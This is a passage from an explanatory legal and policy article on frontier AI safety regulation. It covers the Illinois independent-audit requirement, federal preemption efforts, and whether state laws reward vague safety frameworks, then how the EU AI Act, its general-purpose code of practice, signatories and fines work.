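From 2028, the Illinois law requires a large developer to hire an independent auditor every year to check whether it has complied with the law, including by following its own framework. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues call Illinois the first state to require this (*Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the change as a move from relying on companies' own reports to requiring independent checks.

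The auditor must know about the safety of frontier models and must have no financial interest in the developer. The developer chooses and pays the auditor, but can't make the fee depend on the result. The developer must show the auditor unredacted versions of what it has published and any other material reasonably needed for the audit, but it may restrict note-taking or require the auditor to work on its premises.

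The auditor then writes a report on whether the developer has "substantially complied", any material departures from the rules and the reasons for them, and how well its internal controls work. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish it and a summary, with redactions for matters such as trade secrets and security.

An audit would expose the developer that skipped the biologists. Without one, outsiders might have learned of the omission only from a whistleblower or an investigation. But an auditor would have little to report about the developer that properly replaced its two-week trial with an afternoon of questions, because the auditor checks whether the company followed its rules. The Illinois law doesn't require an opinion on whether those rules are strict enough to protect anyone.

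Annual audits are also slow to catch violations. A model released in January might be in use for most of a year before anyone notices that the developer skipped a test. The prospect of an audit could still discourage the developer from skipping tests, especially since the developer would have to publish the audit's findings.

California and New York both considered requiring independent audits. CSIS reports that the first version of New York's RAISE Act required them, but legislators removed the requirement after fierce opposition. It also reports that California's legislators added an audit requirement to SB 53 in July 2025 and then removed it. Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026) reports that Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, predicted that audits could return under California's next governor.

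### Federal attempts to override the state laws

In 2025 Congress considered a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws and dropped it. That December, President Trump signed an executive order that set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and outlined ways to restrict federal funding to states with "onerous" AI laws. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a light-touch national law that would override state laws it considered too burdensome. DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) suggested that the New York and California laws could be prime targets for a challenge.

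An executive order can't repeal a state statute, so SB 53 stays in force unless a court strikes it down or Congress overrides it. SB 53 provides that it doesn't apply where federal law overrides it. If Congress overrode all three state laws without replacing the duty to follow a framework, legal claims over a broken framework would again depend on the law of promises, misleading statements and negligence. But CSIS found that the state laws were influencing ideas for a federal bill, so that bill might contain a similar duty.

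As of June 2026, the federal government had not required companies to follow their own frameworks. A federal order issued that month, after a new Anthropic model raised cybersecurity concerns, set up only a voluntary scheme for companies to give the government early access to their models.

### Do these laws reward vague frameworks?

Supporters can fairly say that these laws turn pledges into duties. A large enough developer must publish a framework and follow it, even if it never made a voluntary commitment. The state can enforce the law without showing that the company made a promise to a particular person, that a customer relied on the framework, or that anyone was harmed. The company also can't end its duty by dropping its framework.

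According to Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, SB 53 requires companies to "basically just adopt a voluntary safety plan" of their choice, communicate honestly about it and not violate it. He was arguing that OpenAI had no excuse for failing to meet such a low standard, but his description also shows why companies might write undemanding frameworks.

Suppose one developer promises not to release a model until its safeguards stop 95% of test attacks, then releases one whose safeguards stop 93%. It has broken its framework and could owe $1 million, which it could have avoided by leaving the number out of its promise. Another developer promises "appropriate" safeguards and releases a similar model whose safeguards stop 60%. It can argue that 60% was appropriate, though its model is much easier to misuse.

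Existing frameworks use phrases like "may consider", which already give companies a lot of room to make this argument. Stelling and colleagues wrote that it is legally unclear what counts as a violation under SB 53. They concluded that current frameworks are better suited to helping companies improve their own risk management than to letting outsiders hold them to account.

It is harder to show that the laws have made frameworks vaguer. Companies were loosening their commitments before SB 53 took effect, and some had other reasons to do so. The maximum penalty is also low. A developer that expects to earn far more than $1 million by launching early has little reason to fear the penalty, and so little reason to rewrite its framework to avoid it. Bad publicity or a lawsuit from investors might worry it more.

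A vague framework does not protect a developer from other claims either. All three states made these duties additional to those under other laws, so a developer that carelessly injures someone can still be liable in negligence even if it fully followed its framework.

Legislators could reduce the incentive by requiring every company's framework to include thresholds that an outsider could check, or by requiring several months' notice before a company weakens its framework. They could also set some of the standards themselves. Varona (2026) reported in *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework* that California published recommendations for new legislation in November 2026, including safety and security standards and continuing oversight of developers. If those standards specified how well a model's safeguards had to work, a developer could no longer lower the requirement by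 editing its own framework.

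## The European code of practice as a way to show compliance

In the European Union, a developer's main legal duties come from a statute, the AI Act, so the developer can't lighten them by editing its own safety framework, as it could in California. The EU's voluntary code of practice describes one way for developers to show that they have met those duties.

Tax offers a rough comparison. A self-employed courier may be able to choose between claiming a flat rate for every mile she drives and keeping her receipts to claim what the van actually cost her, but she has to pay the tax either way.

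### What the AI Act requires

The Act applies to companies that place general-purpose AI models on the European market, wherever they are based. The European Commission's *Article 53*, the official text of the main provision, requires every provider of such a model to:

- keep technical documentation and give it to regulators on request;
- tell companies that build products on the model what it can and can't do;
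- have a policy for complying with copyright law;
- publish a summary of the content it used to train the model.

Providers of free, open-source models don't have to do the first two, unless the model poses "systemic risk". These are roughly the most capable models, which could cause harm across the EU. According to the European Commission, the Act currently presumes that a model is capable enough if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of California's threshold. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *An Introduction to the Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI* estimates that only 5 to 15 companies worldwide have such models.

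Article 55 also requires those companies to evaluate their models with state-of-the-art methods, including attempts to make them misbehave, and to assess and mitigate systemic risks, according to the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Article 55 Obligations for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models with Systemic Risk*. They must report serious incidents and protect their models from cyberattacks. The systemic risks go beyond the disasters in the American state laws and, CSIS notes, include large-scale manipulation and violations of people's rights.

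Article 55 does not mention a safety framework. European law requires a developer to have one only if the developer chooses to show compliance through the code.

### Three routes to compliance

A provider can show that it has met its duties by following a code of practice, complying with a European harmonised standard, or demonstrating "alternative adequate means of compliance", which the Commission then assesses. The same options apply to the duties on systemic risk under *Article 55*.

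Article 56 covers how such codes are drawn up. The Commission's AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models, appointed thirteen independent experts to write the first one. More than 1,400 people and organisations took part in the consultations. The Commission published the code on 10 July 2025. Three weeks later, the AI Office and a board of national representatives judged it an adequate way to show compliance.

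The code has twelve commitments, ten of them in a chapter on safety and security. The other two chapters deal with transparency and copyright. The wording ties the commitments to the Act. The first, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, begins "In order to fulfil the obligations in Article 53(1)" and then states what "Signatories commit to". The European Commission says that the code "does not impose obligations" and only helps providers meet those they already have. On this view, the code resembles a constitutive convention, because it defines what following it involves, while providers' duties come from the Act.

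### What the safety chapter asks of a signatory

Under the Safety and Security chapter, a signatory has to write a safety framework, follow it and keep it up to date. In outline, the process works like this:

1. The company identifies the systemic risks its model could pose. It must always consider four: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.
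2. For each risk, it normally defines measurable tiers based on what a model can do, including at least one that the model has not reached. It describes the safeguards each tier calls for, and estimates when it will have a model that passes the highest tier its models have reached so far.
3. It tests the model. It must also have qualified outsiders test it, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the company has looked for suitable evaluators and found none.
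4. It goes ahead only if it judges the risks acceptable by the criteria in its framework. Otherwise it must do something about them, such as adding safeguards or withholding the model.
5. It sends the AI Office its framework and a report on each model. It must also report serious incidents, within two to fifteen days depending on the harm.

The second step addresses a weakness of the American state laws, which let a company promise "appropriate" safeguards without saying more. Under the code, tiers must be measurable. The company still decides where to set them and how much risk to accept, but the Commission does not have to agree. If a developer set its biological threshold so high that no model could reach it, the Commission could conclude that it had failed to mitigate the risk as Article 55 requires.

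Stelling and colleagues gave published frameworks low scores for defining acceptable risk, which suggests that companies may not have been ready for this. However, companies may give the AI Office something more precise than they publish. The code requires a signatory to publish only a summary of its framework, and only where publication is necessary for dealing with systemic risk.

### Anthropic, xAI and Meta

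Kroet (2025) reported that the first list of signatories had 26 companies, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft and IBM. The European Commission listed 28 full signatories in April 2026. By September, the list in the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* had 21, with eight names removed and one added. None of the changes involved the leading developers. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI remained on the list, and Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) named the same five as signatories in October. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Meta were not on the September list, and xAI had signed only the safety chapter.

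Anthropic signed the whole code, so although it has dropped its own promise to pause unilaterally, it is still committed to going ahead with a model only if it judges the systemic risks acceptable. It could leave the code too, since the European Commission allows signatories to withdraw at any time. But it would still have to mitigate systemic risks under Article 55 for as long as it offered a model with such risks in Europe. Article 55 is no substitute for the old promise, because it doesn't specify when a developer must pause, but Anthropic can't rewrite it.

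xAI has the same duties as Anthropic, but has to find another way to show that it meets the ones on transparency and copyright. The safety chapter also bears on xAI's habit of revising its framework without explanation. A signatory must record how and why it changed its framework and give the AI Office the new version within five business days. The public may never see the explanation.

Meta refused to sign the code, as PPC Land reported in July 2025. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, said the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. Meta still has to comply with Article 53, and with Article 55 if it offers a model with systemic risk in Europe. Releasing that model's weights for anyone to download would not exempt Meta.

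A company in Meta's position must tell the AI Office what measures it has taken and is expected to explain how they satisfy the Act. The European Commission suggests a gap analysis, which compares the company's measures with those in the code. Meta could offer its own safety framework as part of its evidence, and the Commission would decide whether that was enough.

| | Anthropic | xAI | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|
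| What it signed | All three chapters | Safety and security only | Nothing |
| Duties under the Act | Article 53, and Article 55 for models with systemic risk | The same | The same |
| How it shows compliance on transparency and copyright | By following the code | By other adequate means | By other adequate means |
| How it shows compliance on safety | By following the code | By following the code | By other adequate means |
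| If it departs from the safety chapter | It must show that it met Article 55 in some other way | The same | It has no commitment to depart from |

### Why the code is weaker than a harmonised standard

A harmonised standard is a technical document that a European standards body writes at the Commission's request. Once the Commission has published a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal, a company that follows the standard gets a presumption of conformity, which means regulators assume it complies with the duties the standard covers until somebody shows otherwise. No harmonised standard exists yet for general-purpose AI models.

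AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* also credits the code with this effect, but Article 53 reserves the presumption for harmonised standards. Following the code is only evidence of compliance. Suppose the Commission doubts whether a developer tested its model well enough. If the developer had followed a harmonised standard for testing, the Commission would have to show why the developer had still broken the Act. If it had followed the code, the Commission would weigh that with the other evidence. The difference may not matter much in ordinary cases, because the Commission has said it will focus on checking whether signatories keep to the code.

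In *James Elliott Construction v Irish Asphalt* (2016), the EU Court of Justice explained how a voluntary standard can have legal effects. James Elliott had built a youth centre in Dublin using crushed stone from Irish Asphalt. Cracks appeared in the floors and ceilings, and the company spent €1.55 million on repairs. It blamed pyrite, a mineral that can make stone swell, and sued Irish Asphalt for breach of contract. The dispute depended partly on a harmonised standard for crushed stone, and the Irish Supreme Court asked the European court whether it had the power to interpret such a standard.

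The court held that it did, because the standard was part of EU law. The Commission had requested the standard and supervised its development, and publishing the reference had given it legal effects. Stone that met the standard was presumed fit for use, which helped it to be sold throughout the EU. The court reached this conclusion even though a private body had written the standard and a manufacturer could prove in other ways that its stone was fit for use.

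The code of practice could arguably be treated in the same way, because the AI Office organised the drafting, public bodies judged the result adequate, and the Act gives it a role in proving compliance. But that role is smaller than a harmonised standard's, and the court was dealing with a long-established system for product standards. If the court accepted the argument, it could settle disputes about what the code means, which would matter to a signatory that disagreed with the AI Office.

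The ruling also limits the legal protection a company gets from following a standard. The presumption didn't oblige the Irish courts to find that the stone was good enough under the contract. By the same reasoning, a developer that followed the code in full could still lose a lawsuit by someone its model injured.

### The Commission's powers

The duties in Articles 53 and 55 took effect on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them with fines for another year. Signatories had an advantage during that year because the AI Office would treat any that had not yet carried out every commitment as acting in good faith and would not accuse them of violating the Act. Models on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

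Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to inspect models, restrict access to them and fine their providers (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). It can start by demanding documents and information. If those aren't enough, it can evaluate the model. It can then ask the provider to reduce a risk or, if necessary, to withdraw the model from the European market.

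The maximum fine is 3% of the provider's worldwide turnover in the previous year or €15 million, whichever is higher. The percentage applies once turnover passes €500 million, so a company with a turnover of €20 billion could owe up to €600 million, a far larger penalty than California's $1 million per violation. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must find that the provider acted intentionally or negligently and give it a chance to respond. The Court of Justice can then cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

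The AI Office first used its investigative powers on 29 August 2026, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. It sent one set of demands about safety, security, outside evaluations and how models are monitored after release. The Commission didn't name the recipients, but Henna Virkkunen, the technology commissioner, reportedly confirmed that they included developers of some of the most advanced models. The AI Office sent another set to more than 30 companies that had neither published a summary of their training data nor joined informal talks with it.

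In October, Arab48 reported that the Commission was reviewing replies from more than 30 companies, some of them Chinese. It said the replies were about safety and security, whereas Mondaq connects that number with training data and copyright. In either case, a demand for information is not a finding that anyone broke the law.

### Can the Commission fine a company for breaking the code?

The European Commission's *Article 101* contains four grounds for a fine:

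- infringing the relevant provisions of the Act;
- ignoring a demand for information, or giving an incorrect, incomplete or misleading answer;
- failing to take a measure that the Commission has requested;
- refusing to give the Commission access to a model for an evaluation.

Breaking the code is not among them. The Act has a separate procedure for making a company's commitments binding. If a provider under scrutiny offers to reduce a systemic risk, Article 93 allows the Commission to make the offer binding by decision. That procedure would have little purpose if signing the code already created an obligation.

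Suppose a signatory releases a model with systemic risk without the outside evaluation that the code calls for. It has broken a commitment, but not necessarily the law. If its own staff tested the model just as thoroughly, it may be able to convince the Commission that it met Article 55. CSIS points out that the Act itself doesn't require third-party evaluations. If the company's own tests were poor, it can be fined for infringing Article 55, as could a non-signatory such as Meta. If it told the AI Office that outsiders had tested the model, it can be fined for giving misleading information, even if its own tests were good.

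Unlike a large developer in California, a European signatory that departs from its own framework can still try to show that what it did instead was equally good.

When the Commission sets the size of a fine, Article 101 requires it to take account of commitments the company made in a code of practice. This could help a signatory that had carried out most of its commitments. It is less clear that a company should get credit for commitments it ignored, and the Commission might even treat them as a sign that the company knew what it should have been doing.

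Consumer law provides another way to penalise a signatory. Under the EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005, breaking a code of conduct can count as misleading consumers if the business has told them it follows the code, the commitment is firm and verifiable, and the breach is likely to affect what they decide to buy. A developer that advertised its signature but skipped the outside evaluations might break this rule, much as Google got into trouble in the United States over the advertising industry's code. National authorities and courts apply the directive, so they could act without the AI Office.

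The Commission is therefore right that the code adds no duties under the AI Act, but signing it may still create a moral duty. A signatory "commits" to specific actions. The Commission wants the form signed by someone with the authority to bind the company, and it relies on that signature when deciding how closely to watch the company. This looks much like a promise to the Commission. Because a signatory may withdraw at any time, the promise is to follow the code for as long as the company remains on the list. A developer could honourably withdraw before skipping an evaluation, but it would break its word if it skipped the evaluation while still on the list.

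### How voluntary is signing?

Some critics think companies have less choice than the word "voluntary" suggests. In its *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025), ALLAI expects signatories to face fewer audits and simpler requests for information, while companies that don't sign face closer scrutiny and more paperwork. The European Commission also warns that companies outside the code may get more demands for information and for access to their models, because the AI Office will know less about what they are doing. Lawyers at William Fry, cited in Digital Watch's *GPAI Code of Practice creates legal uncertainty for non-signatories*, think the code leaves such companies unsure of their legal position.

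In November 2023, while the EU was still negotiating the Act, the governments of France, Germany and Italy proposed "mandatory self-regulation" for the models on which other AI products are built. Interface's *Soft Law, Hard Risks?* (2025) finds a similar mixture of voluntary and compulsory elements in the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, where formally voluntary codes can have legal consequences in practice.

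A company that doesn't sign the code may face more paperwork and more questions, but that doesn't by itself make signing compulsory. A regulator that knows less about a company has a legitimate reason to ask it more. The case would be different if the Commission sent demands to punish companies for refusing to sign, but the demands of August 2026 aren't evidence of that. According to Mondaq, the AI Office chose the 30 or so companies because they had not published their summaries or talked to the office. The developers of the most advanced models also received demands, and most of the leading developers are signatories, so signing probably didn't spare them.

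Meta's refusal and xAI's partial signature are also evidence that companies can decline to sign all or part of the code. But both can pay for the lawyers and gap analyses needed to show compliance another way, and a small company might find that the code is the only route it can afford. This problem rarely arises with the safety chapter, because few small companies can afford to train a model with systemic risk.

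A better criticism is that the code influences what the Act requires even of companies that rejected it. If Meta has to explain how its measures compare with the code's, the code becomes the benchmark, and any mistake in it affects everybody. Verfassungsblog (2025) published an argument that the code's third draft went beyond the Act, and that approving it unchanged would exceed the Commission's powers. The final version's requirement for outside evaluators is open to the same complaint, since the Act doesn't mention them. The Commission can answer that Article 55 requires state-of-the-art evaluation and that outside testing is one good way to provide it, but that answer is sound only as long as the Commission accepts other good ways in practice.

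Article 56 also lets the Commission give a code "general validity" throughout the EU by a formal decision. The Act doesn't define how this would affect companies that haven't signed. On one reading, the code would become the only acceptable way to show compliance, so Meta would have to follow it despite refusing to sign. That obligation would come from the Commission's decision and the Act.
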